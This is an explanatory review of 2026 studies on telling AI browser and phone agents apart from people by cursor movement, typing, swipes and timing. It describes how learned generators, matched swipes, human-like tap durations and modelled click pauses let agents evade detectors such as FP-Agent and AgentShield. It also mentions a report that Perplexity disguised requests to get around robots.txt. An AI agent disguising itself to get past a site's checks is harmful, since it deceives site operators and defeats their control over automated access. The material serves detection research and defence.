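To test this, the researchers removed every feature they considered tied to the task, including typing speed, scroll timing and the pauses between actions. Nine features of movement, clicks and event timing remained. Two kinds of model still identified every agent, and detection stayed at 100% for all five levels of imitation. The presence of typing or scrolling therefore can't explain the result.

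But one of the remaining features, the rate of mousemove events, also depends on the task. Someone dragging a puzzle piece moves the mouse almost constantly, whereas someone reading an article may leave it still for a minute. The agent's tasks included reading Wikipedia and scrolling through long pages, so the low rate in its sessions may reflect the tasks as well as the software.

The human and agent recordings also differed in format. Many of the human files store the cursor's position at fixed intervals, by default 240 times a second, and the researchers reconstructed the clicks from changes in the mouse button's state. The agent files contain the events that a browser reported. Features based on event counts and click lengths can pick up these format differences, and removing the task-related features does not solve this problem. Recording people with the same script, on the same ten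 tasks, would give a fairer baseline.

The false-positive rate is therefore less certain than the detection rate. In the tests with all features, the detectors mislabeled about 0.7% to 1.5% of the human sessions, always as conventional bots rather than agents. Those figures apply to people solving CAPTCHAs, and the study did not measure how often the detectors would flag people who were reading, shopping or filling in forms.

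The agent data also cover only one language model and one automation interface. The researchers expect other tools that control Chrome through the same protocol to leave similar signs, but they did not test any. They excluded agents that send input through the operating system, because that input passes through more of the chain that a real mouse uses. They think such agents would probably evade their detector.

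### Imitating touch on a phone

Phone apps already block some agents. Zhu and colleagues report that in late 2025 the Chinese messaging app WeChat logged out people using phones with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which operates other apps by simulating taps. Some banking apps displayed security warnings. The assistant used a special permission to inject touches, so the incident does not show that the apps recognized it by its touch behavior.

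Zhu and colleagues recorded people and five agents using 21 apps on one phone model, the Xiaomi Mi Max 2. The unmodified agents swiped in straight lines, and their taps lasted almost no time, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 seconds for most human taps. One agent typically paused for 5 to 10 seconds between actions and another for 50 to 80 seconds, while most human pauses were very short.

The researchers used simple rules that each compare one measurement, such as tap duration, with a threshold. They also trained an SVM and XGBoost on 24 features of each swipe. In some tests, the agent used the altered input while it carried out tasks. In others, the researchers altered the recorded input afterward, which isolates the effect on the detector. The table gives accuracies for social media apps, and its last column shows how often the agent completed its task.

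| Agent input | How tested | Best single swipe feature | XGBoost, all swipe features | Pause rule | Tap rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Live | 99.7% | 100% | 88.4% | 99.8% | 48% |
| Artificially curved swipes | Altered recordings | 85.1% | 98.2% | 88.4% | 99.8% | – |
| Matched human swipes | Altered recordings | 71.9% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 99.8% | – |
| Matched human swipes | Live | 76.5% | 100% | 90.6% | 99.8% | 67% |
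| Matched swipes and human tap durations | Live | 82.9% | 97.7% | 88.0% | 63.4% | 56% |
| The same, with added gestures | Live | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 60.0% | 62.1% | 45% |

Matching the distribution of human tap durations cut the accuracy of the tap rule from 99.8% to 63.4%. A tap involves little movement, so such a rule can measure little besides its duration.

Swipes were much harder to disguise. In the altered recordings, matched human swipes reduced the accuracy of the best single feature to 71.9%, but XGBoost's accuracy was still 94.5%. Each feature of the adjusted swipes had fairly realistic values, but the combinations were unusual. As in the typing tests, checking one feature at a time made the input seem more human than it was.

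The drop to 94.5% was the agents' best result. In the other four groups of apps, XGBoost's accuracy on altered recordings with matched swipes was between 97.4% and 99.3%. In the live social media tests without added gestures, it was 97.7% or 100%.

Several factors could explain why matched swipes were easier to detect in live use. The agents may have chosen different swipes on new tasks, and the vertical start and end positions of swipes did separate agents from people better in the live data. The phone also had to carry out the live swipes, which could have added delivery artifacts that edited recordings lack. Zhu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

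### When extra activity makes an agent easier to detect

An agent's long pauses are hard to remove because the language model needs time to choose each action. Zhu and colleagues filled the pauses with small circular gestures that were not part of the task. This lowered the pause rule's accuracy from 88% to 60%, but raised the accuracy of the best single swipe feature from 82.9% to over 99.9% and that of the SVM from 87.5% to 99.6%.

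The added circular gestures were all alike, so they formed a distinct pattern. They also far outnumbered the agents' real swipes. Three agents made about 1,300 swipes in the recordings without added gestures and about 60,700 in the recordings with them. The high accuracy therefore mainly reflects how easy the circles were to recognize. The test doesn't show whether more varied gestures would be less conspicuous.

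The gestures also interfered with the tasks. In travel apps, agents with matched swipes and human tap durations completed 71% of their tasks, but only 15% after the researchers added the gestures. An extra touch can open a menu or scroll the page, and the agent then acts without having detected the change. Smaller differences in completion rates are less meaningful. For example, on social media, agents with matched swipes completed more tasks than unmodified agents, although a more human swipe gives no obvious advantage.

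Zhu and colleagues also found it difficult to disguise where a swipe ends. Agents tend to aim for the center of a button, while people's touches are more scattered. Randomly shifting the endpoint could make an agent look more human, but the agent would sometimes miss the button. In the live social media tests with matched swipes and human tap durations, the vertical position of the endpoint alone separated agents from people with 73% accuracy, up from 62% for unmodified agents.

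## How quickly behavioral features lose power

Imitation weakens some behavioral features far more than others. In social media apps, Zhu and colleagues could separate an unmodified agent's swipes from people's with 99.7% accuracy using only the largest deviation from a straight line. When the agent used matched human swipes and tap durations, this feature's accuracy fell to 55%, close to guessing. Accuracy also fell from 99% to 65% for path efficiency and from 86% to 69% for duration, but it rose from 64% to 78% for median acceleration.

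Classifiers that combine features lose power more slowly. For unmodified swipes, five to ten randomly chosen features were enough for nearly 100% accuracy. For matched swipes, an SVM using all 24 features still reached 85% to 95% accuracy, and XGBoost did better.

### Learned generators compared with heuristic ones

Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues measured the same kind of loss for typing and cursor movement in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026). They compared their own learned generators with public heuristic ones, including Ghost-cursor, which Liu and colleagues tested in 2024. For each generator, they trained an XGBoost classifier on human and generated traces, then tested it on people not in the training data.

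The classifier received 19 typing features, including hold times, overlaps between keys, and how many characters a typist enters after a mistake before starting to correct it. It also received 11 cursor movement features, covering path shape, timing, speed and acceleration. The researchers also tested detectors trained only on human input and detectors trained only on the output of heuristic generators. The table gives ROC-AUC.

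| Input | XGBoost trained on the same generator | Isolation forest trained only on people | Detector trained only on heuristic generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, heuristic generators | 0.998–0.999 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.97–0.996 |
| Typing, learned generator | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Cursor, heuristic generators | 0.9999 | 0.99 | – |
| Cursor, learned generator | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Classifiers could still separate the heuristic generators' output from human input almost perfectly, but the learned generators' output was much harder to detect. A classifier-free measure of the distance between distributions supports this result, with the learned output at most about a tenth as far from human input as the heuristic output.

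Nilforushan and colleagues could not obtain the generators from BeCAPTCHA-Mouse or DMTG, so their results compare hand-written rules with new learned generators. The results don't show how much learned generators have improved since 2024, or whether a detector trained on older learned generators would recognize the new ones.

### What retraining recovers

A detector trained only on heuristic generators did no better than chance on input from learned generators. Training on the learned generators' output raised ROC-AUC from 0.50 to 0.68 for typing and from 0.49 to 0.72 for cursor movement. These gains closed roughly two-fifths of the gap to the near-perfect scores on heuristic input.

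The gain is smaller at a threshold a website could use. If scores are normally distributed, as the earlier calculations assumed, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 5% of the generated texts and 7% of the cursor movements, compared with 1% for a detector that guesses.

Retraining needs samples of the attack because the best classifier compares how likely a person is to produce a trace with how likely the generator is to produce it. Human recordings provide information only about the first. For example, a heuristic generator might correct every typing mistake immediately, while people often type a few more characters before they notice. A classifier trained on that generator's output learns to flag immediate corrections. If a learned generator delays its corrections as people do but makes its key hold times slightly too even, the classifier gives its typing the same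 scores as human typing. The evenness is detectable, but the classifier did not learn to use it because it did not distinguish human from generated typing in the training data.

Training detectors only on human data requires no attack samples, but it recovered little detection power here. Nilforushan and colleagues reported the larger of the ROC-AUC and 1 minus the ROC-AUC. By this measure, the isolation forest scored 0.51 and a one-class SVM 0.52 on the learned cursor movements. On typing, they scored 0.64 and 0.61, close to the 0.68 from a classifier trained on the attack. But a score of 0.64 on this measure could mean that the detector rated generated typing as more normal than human typing, which can happen if a generator avoids the extremes of human behavior. A site without attack samples would not know which direction to treat as suspicious.

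### How stable the 0.68 and 0.72 are

Both figures are for one classifier with one set of features. Another classifier might find differences that these summary features discard, such as the order of slow and fast keystrokes, so the figures aren't an upper limit on detection.

The human baseline for cursor movement was also very small, with test data from three people, one of whom supplied only 32 of the 4,000 test pairs. ROC-AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across individuals. A website with thousands of visitors could get a noticeably different average, and even a good average could hide people whose movements the classifier cannot tell from generated ones.

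When the researchers compared the same cursor generator with human browsing traces from another dataset, ROC-AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.99. If the scores were normally distributed, that would raise the share of generated movements caught at a 1% false-positive rate from about 7% to 85%. The browsing traces came from a different task and had a point about every 16 milliseconds instead of every 9, and either difference could have made the generated movements stand out. A generator can closely match the recordings it learned from and still be easy to distinguish from people doing something else, but part of the 0.99 may reflect the recording equipment rather than the movement.

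Typing results were steadier, with a ROC-AUC of 0.68 for full sentences and 0.65 to 0.68 for short form fields, though the form test had very few human sessions.

### Transfer at the level of a whole session

Real detectors can combine behavior with other evidence, so the researchers also tested transfer on whole sessions. They trained a detector on measures of movement and typing and on checks for contradictions in what the browser reported. Each time, they left one family of tools that conceal automation out of training, then tested the detector on that family.

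The detector reached an ROC-AUC of 0.91 to 0.96 on three existing families, but 0.53 on the researchers' own agent, where it flagged none of 12 sessions. ROC-AUC gives a fairer comparison than the number of flagged sessions because the actual false-positive rate varied between 3.2% and 7.9% across the tests. The detector therefore transferred to unfamiliar tools that shared detectable flaws with the ones in training, but not to the agent designed to remove those flaws.

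Browser evidence also transferred poorly to new devices. On Wang and colleagues' data, a simple classifier using browser and network properties reached an ROC-AUC of 0.98 on unfamiliar browser configurations but only 0.62 on unfamiliar devices. The agents had run on only seven devices, so much of the classifier's apparent success came from recognizing those machines.

### Acceptance and resemblance

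Nilforushan and colleagues also tested FP-Agent, the classifier that Wang and colleagues had released, without retraining it. They ran 30 sessions for each of 18 combinations of browser and input. With the automation software's default input, FP-Agent labeled none of the sessions as human. When the learned generators supplied both cursor movement and typing, it labeled all 30 sessions as human in each of two browsers.

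But FP-Agent also accepted Ghost-cursor sessions, giving them an average probability of being human that rounded to 100%. After training on output from Ghost-cursor, a heuristic generator, XGBoost distinguished it from people with an ROC-AUC of 0.9999. The movements did not closely resemble human ones, but FP-Agent did not test for the differences.

Its features count cursor activity but do not measure the cursor's speed or acceleration. Because the agents in its training data produced only one mousemove event per click, a stream of these events reliably indicated a person until an agent generated one too. Generated cursor movement alone raised the average human probability to between 98% and 100%, even though the typing remained mechanical, while generated typing alone left the average between 2% and 32%.

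A random forest trained on the same data, however, flagged all 24 sessions in which the agent imitated people in only typing or only cursor movement. It flagged none of the 12 sessions from the complete agent, and it wrongly flagged 2.6% of people in a separate test group. The choice of features and model can therefore change the verdict even with the same training data.

AgentShield, another released detector, scores completed web forms. It flagged all 139 sessions by unmodified agents but none of the 10 sessions in which a heuristic tool supplied the input. Nilforushan and colleagues attributed these misses to the large amount of cursor movement the tool produced. The tool held keys for an average of 25 to 30 milliseconds, compared with 108 to 115 for people. When the researchers trained XGBoost on these sessions, it separated the tool from people with an ROC-AUC of 1.00 for typing and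 0.99 for mouse input.

AgentShield also flagged none of 10 sessions with the learned generators, for which the typing ROC-AUC was 0.65. Sessions with the heuristic and learned generators were accepted equally often, but classifiers trained on the generators' output showed a large difference in how human-like the input was.

### A signal at the join between moving and clicking

In live form sessions, speed and straightness each separated the agent using the learned generator from people about as well as guessing, with ROC-AUCs of 0.50 and 0.53. A classifier with nine mouse features still reached 0.986, which revealed a weakness in the generator that tests of isolated movements had missed.

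The difference was in the pause before the click. People waited a median of 58 milliseconds after the last cursor movement, while the agent waited about 16. The cursor generator had learned how to reach a target but not how long to pause there, because the click was a separate action. After the researchers modeled the pause on recordings of other people, the classifier's ROC-AUC fell to 0.782. AgentShield flagged no sessions in either version, so its results didn't reflect the problem or the improvement.

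A feature that separates bots from humans almost perfectly can lose much of its value after one change to the attack. The pause was easy to imitate because it is a single quantity. As with the matched swipes, the remaining features still contained some information. A result of 0.782 would have been unusual with random labels (p = 0.03).

These numbers are imprecise because the test had only 11 human sessions, from six AgentShield authors, and 10 agent sessions. By a standard formula, an ROC-AUC of 0.78 from samples this small has a standard error of about 0.10. The researchers compared each version with the heuristic tool and with shuffled labels but did not directly test the difference between the two versions. Typing gives a rough measure of the noise, since its ROC-AUC fell from 0.680 to 0.646 between the two sets of sessions even though the typing generator had not changed. The drop for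 mouse input was six times as large, so chance probably does not explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

The next difference may be in how long an agent takes to decide what to do. One form revealed more fields after certain answers. The agent started filling in a new field after 3.7 seconds on average, and people after 4.7. The agent's times ranged only from 3.3 to 4.2 seconds, while people's ranged from 2.2 to 9.0.

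All of the agent's reaction times fell within the human range, so no single one would justify a flag. A site would have to notice that the times were too similar across several sessions or several fields. The evidence for this signal is also thin, with five agent sessions and six human ones. After the researchers modeled the pause before clicks, a classifier of pacing reached an ROC-AUC of 0.59 across both forms, a score not significantly different from chance. In a sample this small, that doesn't show that the agent's pacing matched people's.

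### Why 100% detection in July does not contradict these results

In the July 2026 experiment in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, a detector trained only on unmodified agents still caught every imitation. This appears to conflict with the November result on transfer, in which detectors trained on simpler generators scored about 0.50 on the learned ones.

The July detector could rely on delivery artifacts, such as missing wheel events, that remained at every level of imitation. The detectors in the November transfer tests received only finished traces of typing or cursor movement, so they had to rely on the input itself.

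In a smaller November test, detection depended on how the input was delivered. When ordinary automation software delivered the learned generators' input, a check on the properties of the input events flagged all 12 sessions. A combination of behavioral, browser and consistency checks flagged 3 of 12 sessions from a version that imitated the properties of genuine input events, and none of the 12 from the complete agent, whose browser also concealed signs of automation. With only 12 sessions, the true detection rate for the complete agent could be as high as about 22%.

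The July detector's redundancy also gave less protection than it might seem to. The researchers tried all 6,188 sets of five features, and 1,168 of them (19%) detected every agent at every level. But many of the features reflected the same missing events, so an attacker who restored the events could weaken all those features at once.

Both results can therefore hold for the same generated movement. A site can detect the movement reliably while the software leaves delivery artifacts, but it may do little better than guess once those artifacts are gone. The July result remains relevant because most current web agents send their actions through Playwright or similar interfaces, according to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*.

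### Losses across the studies

The table lists these results with comparable ones from the earlier laboratory tests. "Before" means unmodified or simpler automated input, and "after" means input that imitates people more closely or that the attacker altered to avoid detection. The measures differ between rows, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Feature or detector | Before | After | Retrained on the new input? |
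|---|---|---|---|
| Replay detector (Sadeghpour) | 30 of 30 replays caught | 0 of 30 altered replays caught | No |
| Typing, random forest with 500 people in training (DeAlcala and colleagues) | 0% error | 49% error | No |
| Typing, LSTM with 500 people in training (DeAlcala and colleagues) | 0% error | 1% error | No |
| Delivery artifacts (*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*) | 100% detected | 100% detected | No |
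| FP-Agent (Wang and colleagues) | F1 of 0.9994; no default session accepted in later test | 30 of 30 sessions accepted | No |
| AgentShield | 139 of 139 sessions flagged | 0 of 10 flagged | No |
| Typing, transfer (Nilforushan and colleagues) | ROC-AUC 0.97–0.996 | 0.50 | No |
| Typing, XGBoost (Nilforushan and colleagues) | ROC-AUC 0.998–0.999 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Cursor, XGBoost (Nilforushan and colleagues) | ROC-AUC 0.9999 | 0.72 | Yes |
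| Mouse input on forms, including the pause before clicks (Nilforushan and colleagues) | ROC-AUC 0.986 | 0.782 | Yes |
| Cursor, XGBoost (Liu and colleagues) | 98.7% accuracy on straight lines | 92% on DMTG | Yes |
| Cursor, random forest (BeCAPTCHA-Mouse) | 99.9% accuracy on straight lines | 98.0–99.7% on curves and GAN | Yes |
| Largest sideways deviation of a swipe (Zhu and colleagues) | 99.7% accuracy | 55% | Threshold only |
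| All swipe features, XGBoost (Zhu and colleagues) | 100% accuracy | 94.5–100% | Unclear |

Without retraining, each detector either kept or lost nearly all of its power. The two that kept it, the July detector and the LSTM, probably relied on something that did not change in the new input.

Retraining usually kept classifier accuracy above 90% until the learned generators of November 2026. Those generators are the strongest evidence that movement and typing can become much less useful for detecting bots, even when the defender has samples to retrain on. However, this evidence comes from one research group, and the cursor result changed greatly with a second human dataset.

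### Loss per attacker step and loss per month

Every row in the table measures the effect of a change in the attacker's method, such as replacing a heuristic generator with a learned one, so the table doesn't show how much power a detector on a live website loses in a month.

Publication dates cannot show how quickly a behavioral detector loses power. Wang and colleagues described FP-Agent in May 2026, and by November another group had shown that it accepted generated input. But FP-Agent may have had this weakness when it was released, rather than developing it over those six months. One of the generators it accepted was Ghost-cursor, which researchers had already tested in 2024.

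The monthly loss depends on how many attackers adopt a new method. Let a(m) be the share of bot sessions that use it in month m, and let R_old and R_new be the shares of old and new bots that a fixed detector catches. Its overall detection rate is

R(m) = [1 − a(m)] · R_old + a(m) · R_new

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the old bots and 1% of the new ones. If 10% of bot sessions use the new method, the detector catches about 86% of all bot sessions. If half do, it catches 48%. The same detector could therefore lose power at very different speeds on two websites. A shop that sells scarce tickets might face the new method within weeks, while a small forum might see mostly simple scripts for years.

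No one appears to have published repeated measurements of a cursor or typing classifier on live traffic. The live reCAPTCHA experiments from 2019 and 2022 used different agents and probably different versions of the service, so they don't form a series. Nilforushan and colleagues tested their agent on live websites on a single day in August 2026. Their test recorded only whether a page became accessible, so it doesn't show how behavior affected the result. Iliou and colleagues retrained bots and detectors in turn, but they tracked changes over rounds of adaptation rather than months.

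Researchers in neighboring fields have measured how quickly classifiers lose accuracy. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) trained three classifiers to infer which website a Tor user is visiting from patterns in the encrypted traffic, then tested them without retraining on new data after two and six months. The best classifier's F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.85 and then 0.69, and the worst classifier's fell from 0.93 to 0.76 and then 0.55. The paper attributes the decline to changes in the web pages themselves, which happen even if nobody is trying to evade the classifier.

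*DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors of domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. It trained the detectors on data from one year and tested them on data from later years, up to 2025. Even detectors trained on recent data, such as data from 2023, got much worse within one or two years.

These rates can't be applied to cursor movement or typing, because the data and the causes of change are different. But the decline can be measured the same way, by testing a fixed detector on newly labeled data at regular intervals. The tests need to include human input too, because new mice, trackpads and browsers could change how it looks and raise the false-positive rate even if bots stayed the same.

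The main obstacle to measuring this decline on a live site is the lack of labels showing which sessions are bots. Suppose a detector flags 900 bot sessions in January and 450 in June. Half the bots may have left, or half may now evade detection, and the site's records would look the same in both cases. The site could separate these explanations by running known bots through the detector every month, though they would not represent new methods attackers had adopted. Nilforushan and colleagues propose repeating their benchmark over time with local visitors on different operating systems to track false positives as browsers and defenses change.

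## What the findings imply for capable agents and for websites

A language model plans an AI agent's actions, but separate software can supply the cursor movements and keystrokes. A better model therefore doesn't automatically produce more human-like input.

### Planning and input production

The agent in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* separates the planner, the model that selects each action, from input generation. The researchers could therefore change the input without changing the planner, and they showed that FP-Agent's verdict depended heavily on the input.

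Kang and colleagues also compared AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern running on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so that only the rest of the software varied. AutoGen and Skyvern filled in a form with almost no key presses, while Browser Use's input varied widely from session to session. AutoGen had the longest gaps between events of all six agents tested, whereas Browser Use sent its requests quickly.

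The phone recordings by Zhu and colleagues allow the opposite comparison, because one agent, Mobile-Agent-E, ran on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the phone's accelerometer took readings at a steady rate, the number of readings roughly measures elapsed time. By that measure, the two versions differed by only about 4% in average time per tap or swipe. Across all five agents, which differed in both model and software, the average varied about twelvefold. The quickest agent, AgentCPM, took about twice as long per action as people, and Mobile-Agent-E took about 25 times as long. These averages include any idle time in the recordings.

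A model can still choose among the methods its software offers. Claude did so when Wang and colleagues told it to type, but this did not make its timing human-like.

The division may not last. Zhu and colleagues altered the agents' input in a separate program because that works with any model, but they warn that finding and adapting a recorded movement takes time, during which a popup might close. They suggest training future models to produce human-like movements directly, in which case a better model might also move more convincingly.

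### What a more capable model could add

Choosing an input generator takes little skill because public tools can imitate human input, but writing a good one is harder. No one appears to have published a test in which an agent chose or wrote its own generator to evade a behavioral classifier. AgentShield's developers prompted agents to imitate people but left fully custom agents to future work. In the 2026 experiments with generated input, researchers selected or built the generator themselves.

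Evidence on whether agents can adapt after being blocked is just as limited. Iliou's bots learned to evade a detector through repeated training on its yes-or-no verdicts, not by reasoning about why they were detected. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* assumes an attacker who observes a site's responses and changes the software accordingly. But when a classifier exposed the agent's short pause before clicking, the researchers, rather than the agent, diagnosed and fixed it.

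A more capable model might do this work, for instance by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results. It would still face the same limits as human attackers, since a block doesn't reveal its cause and repeated attempts can look suspicious.

A model that understands pages better might also avoid placing extra gestures where they disrupt its task, as circular gestures did for agents on phones. Zhu and colleagues propose a small, fast "guard agent" that would look for safe places on the screen for these gestures, but they did not build one.

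### Signals in the timing of decisions

Even if an agent's cursor movements were perfectly human-like, a classifier could still use the time between them, which partly depends on how the agent reaches its decisions. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* predicts a pause-think-act cycle, which would give a histogram of these gaps two peaks, one below a second and one above.

The detector in that study did not need its features for the cycle, but it could already use missing browser events, so the result doesn't show that pauses are uninformative. The human recordings could not settle the question either, because people solving CAPTCHAs have little to read.

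Kang and colleagues found distinctive timing. ChatGPT's agent acted in quick bursts separated by long pauses, and seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds, perhaps because it was waiting for confirmation or reasoning for longer. Gemini was slow but regular, and Claude was fast and regular. AutoGen had long gaps, which the researchers attributed to its calling the model before every action. They cautioned that such patterns reflect the design of the whole agent system and may change with the task or website.

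On phones, a simple threshold for the time between actions distinguished unmodified agents from people with 80% to 92% accuracy, depending on the type of app. A threshold for tap duration was at least 98% accurate. The time between actions is probably less reliable because people sometimes stop to read and some agents respond quickly.

Pauses may be more informative when compared with the content of each page than when judged by length alone. At 240 words a minute, a person needs 15 seconds to read 60 words and 150 seconds to read 600. People skim, but their pauses should still tend to grow with the amount of text. If an agent waits 20 seconds on both pages, each pause is plausible on its own, but waiting equally long on both is suspicious. Drawing delays at random from human recordings would not solve this problem, because long pauses would often fall on short pages. None of the 2026 studies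 of agents tested a detector built on this relationship.

A site can also measure how visitors react when a page changes. Kang and colleagues designed their delayed-confirmation page to distinguish agents that wait for feedback from those that continue without it. Four agents skipped the page, so the experiment did not measure their reaction to the delay. The researchers suggest that these agents listed the pages at the start and dropped the last one, while AutoGen and Browser Use decided one step at a time.

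Moving a button while the cursor is moving toward it would be a more demanding test. A person usually needs about a quarter of a second to notice the change and begin correcting the movement. An agent that took the button's position from a screenshot would finish the movement at the old position. An agent that tracked the button might correct its path faster than a person could. No one appears to have tried this against the newest generators. A site that moved its buttons this way would also make real visitors misclick.

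The order of actions is another possible signal. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared people and agents on two image CAPTCHAs. One required selecting the matching pictures in a grid, and the other required selecting every tile that contained part of an object in a single picture. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.77), but the order of clicks and the switches between rows and columns reliably distinguished people from agents. A cursor generator would not hide this difference, because the agent's planner determines the order of clicks. A model with enough examples of human solutions might learn to imitate the human order.

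### Faster models and deliberate delays

An agent can't act until its model has answered, but it can wait longer before acting. If the model takes 20 seconds, the agent can't pause for only three, whereas if the model takes one second, the program can add two more. Faster models therefore let an operator choose how long the agent pauses, and the operator can try to match human pauses like any other feature.

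There are also reasons to expect the signal to last. The program has to estimate how long a person would spend on each page, even one that has just changed unexpectedly. Operators may also use faster computation to let a model reason longer about harder tasks, which would preserve the pauses.

Delays also cost money when an operator works in bulk. Completing 1,000 three-minute tasks an hour requires 50 sessions running at once. If human-like pauses extend each task to ten minutes, the operator needs about 167 sessions, with more browsers and probably more network addresses. A ticket scalper may lose the sale after even a short delay, while someone whose assistant books a single flight loses only a few minutes.

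Pause length alone will probably become a weak signal as models get faster. How pauses relate to content and how a user responds to unexpected changes should be harder to imitate, but researchers have hardly measured either.

Zhu and colleagues expect detectors to shift from identifying whose hand is moving to identifying "whose brain is thinking", and to look for curiosity, distraction and indecision. A detector would need a long session to observe these traits, and people who know exactly what they want may show few of them. It can also be unclear who is doing the thinking, as when a person follows an AI assistant's advice but does the clicking, or dictates every step to an agent.

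### Behavior or declared identity

Behavioral detection is useful in practice because it doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents, which made no apparent attempt to hide their behavior. At least four did not sign their requests to identify themselves, and the researchers recommend behavioral detection as a fallback for such agents. They also expect an arms race, in which the behavioral features they used may become less effective as agents imitate people more closely.

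Blocking undisguised agents reduces unwanted traffic because many operators will not make the effort to disguise their agents. Critics can object that a detector of undisguised agents mostly catches those with no reason to hide. An operator with a strong motive can add an input generator, and FP-Agent has already accepted generated input.

The argument for relying on identity starts from the possibility of perfect imitation. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) states it for a related problem, finding unapproved AI agents on company computers. It describes a running program p by two sets of features:

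x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behavior, such as the number and timing of its connections, and ι(p) is the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. If an agent a and an ordinary program b behave identically, β(a) = β(b), a detector f that uses only behavior must classify both the same way, f(a) = f(b). It therefore either misses the agent or wrongly flags the ordinary program. Likewise, a website that uses only behavior can't distinguish an agent from a person if both produce identical events.

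The logic is sound, but exact matches may be uncommon. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested only simple rules, and it acknowledges that real agents differ from ordinary automation in ways a richer behavioral detector could use.

Identity is also easier to establish on a company's own computers than on the web, because a company can inspect the programs it runs. A website sees only what the visitor's software sends, so a claim of identity is of little use without proof. Kang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare report that Perplexity got around robots.txt, the file where a site states which pages crawlers may visit, by making its requests look like those of ordinary users.

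### Signed requests and personhood credentials

Web Bot Auth, a system that some bot-detection companies have begun to adopt, lets a program prove who operates it. The operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The program signs part of each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A signature is harder to fake than the name a browser reports, which anyone can copy, because forging a signature requires the private key.

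A valid signature establishes who controls the key, but not that the agent is harmless or that a customer approved its actions. The website still has to decide what each operator's agents may do. For example, it might let an agent compare prices but not post comments, or it might charge for access.

Agents can choose whether to sign their requests and which ones to sign. A site can't tell from a missing signature whether a request came from a person or an agent, so it has to rely on behavior and other evidence.

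Voluntary signing can make a behavioral detector's flags less reliable. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 sessions come from agents, and that a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 450 agents and 95 people, so 83% of its flags are right. If 400 of the agents start signing, the detector has only 100 left to find. It then flags 90 agents and the same 95 people, so only 49% of its flags are right, and a flag is a weaker reason to block someone.

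Personhood credentials let people prove that they are people, rather than relying on websites to detect bots. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing a name. Cryptography can also give the holder a different pseudonym on each site, so that sites can't combine their records about that person.

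Such a credential proves that a person obtained it, not that the person is moving the cursor, since a holder can lend it to an agent or sell access to it. It protects a site mainly by limiting scale. If a site allows one account per credential, someone who wants 10,000 accounts needs the credentials of 10,000 people. That would hinder mass registration much more than it would hinder one person's shopping assistant.

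Neither system catches an agent that presents no signature or credential if the site also lets people visit without one. A site could close this gap by requiring every visitor to present one or the other.

| Visitor | Proof is optional | Proof is required |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that signs its requests | The site recognizes it and applies its rules | The same |
| Agent that stays silent | The site has to rely on behavior and other evidence | No access |
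| Agent using a person's credential | Passes as a person | Passes as a person, within the limit per credential |
| Person with a credential | Access | Access |
| Person without a credential | Access, unless a detector wrongly flags them | No access |

A site that requires proof no longer has to classify people by their movements, but it excludes legitimate visitors who lack the necessary documents, have lost the credential or don't trust the issuer. The requirement may be reasonable for opening a bank account, but it's hard to justify for reading the news.

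### Whether agents should act human

Zhu and colleagues argue that agents need human-like behavior to coexist with platforms. Many platforms earn money from attention and advertising, while an agent goes straight to its goal and skips the ads. A platform therefore has a commercial reason to block an agent, even one that does only what its user asked. The researchers add that blocking every agent penalizes people who use AI assistants for accessibility or productivity.

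In the dispute over its Doubao assistant, ByteDance argued that users had authorized the assistant to act for them and that it avoided sensitive operations such as payments. The platforms worried that letting outside programs operate their apps would bypass security checks and let criminals do the same. According to Zhu and colleagues, reports indicated that WeChat had not targeted Doubao specifically and that its existing risk controls had reacted to the automation.

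Imitating human input helps an authorized assistant only by making it harder to distinguish from a fraudulent one. If both pass as people, a platform cannot admit one and block the other. Zhu and colleagues want platforms to distinguish constructive from malicious automation, and agents that declare their identity serve that aim better than agents that imitate people. They conclude from the Doubao dispute that agents without formal agreements or standard security protocols will inevitably run into platforms' defenses.

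However, an agent that identifies itself may be more likely to be blocked. In the Cloudflare test by Wang and colleagues, the controls fully blocked only Manus, which had probably identified itself. Operators have little reason to sign requests if a signature mainly makes their agents easier to block. Sites would have to offer signed agents some benefit, such as reliable access or fewer challenges.

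Zhu and colleagues also defend publishing their methods, arguing that click farms already have secret ways of imitating people and that open research lets defenders prepare. That is a good argument for measuring imitation in a laboratory, but it doesn't establish that ordinary assistants should imitate people on sites that have refused them.

### People whose input looks unusual

Some people produce the same signs that reveal an agent. Someone who navigates by keyboard can activate a button without moving the cursor, so the browser reports a click with no movement before it. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, much like pasting. A detector that relies on missing movement, like the one in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, could therefore flag people who use assistive technology, even if it works well for others.

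The studies contain little evidence about such users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their 56 undergraduates don't represent the full range of human behavior, but say they only aimed to find out whether people and agents can be told apart during realistic tasks. The data suit that aim, but a site that wants to block visitors needs to know more about how these users behave.

Zhu and colleagues included a wider range of ages, but about 65% of their human swipes came from young men and only 5% from elderly participants. The elderly participants took about 30% longer per action than the young men, as measured by the same accelerometer timing. A threshold fitted mostly to young people's input could misclassify older users.

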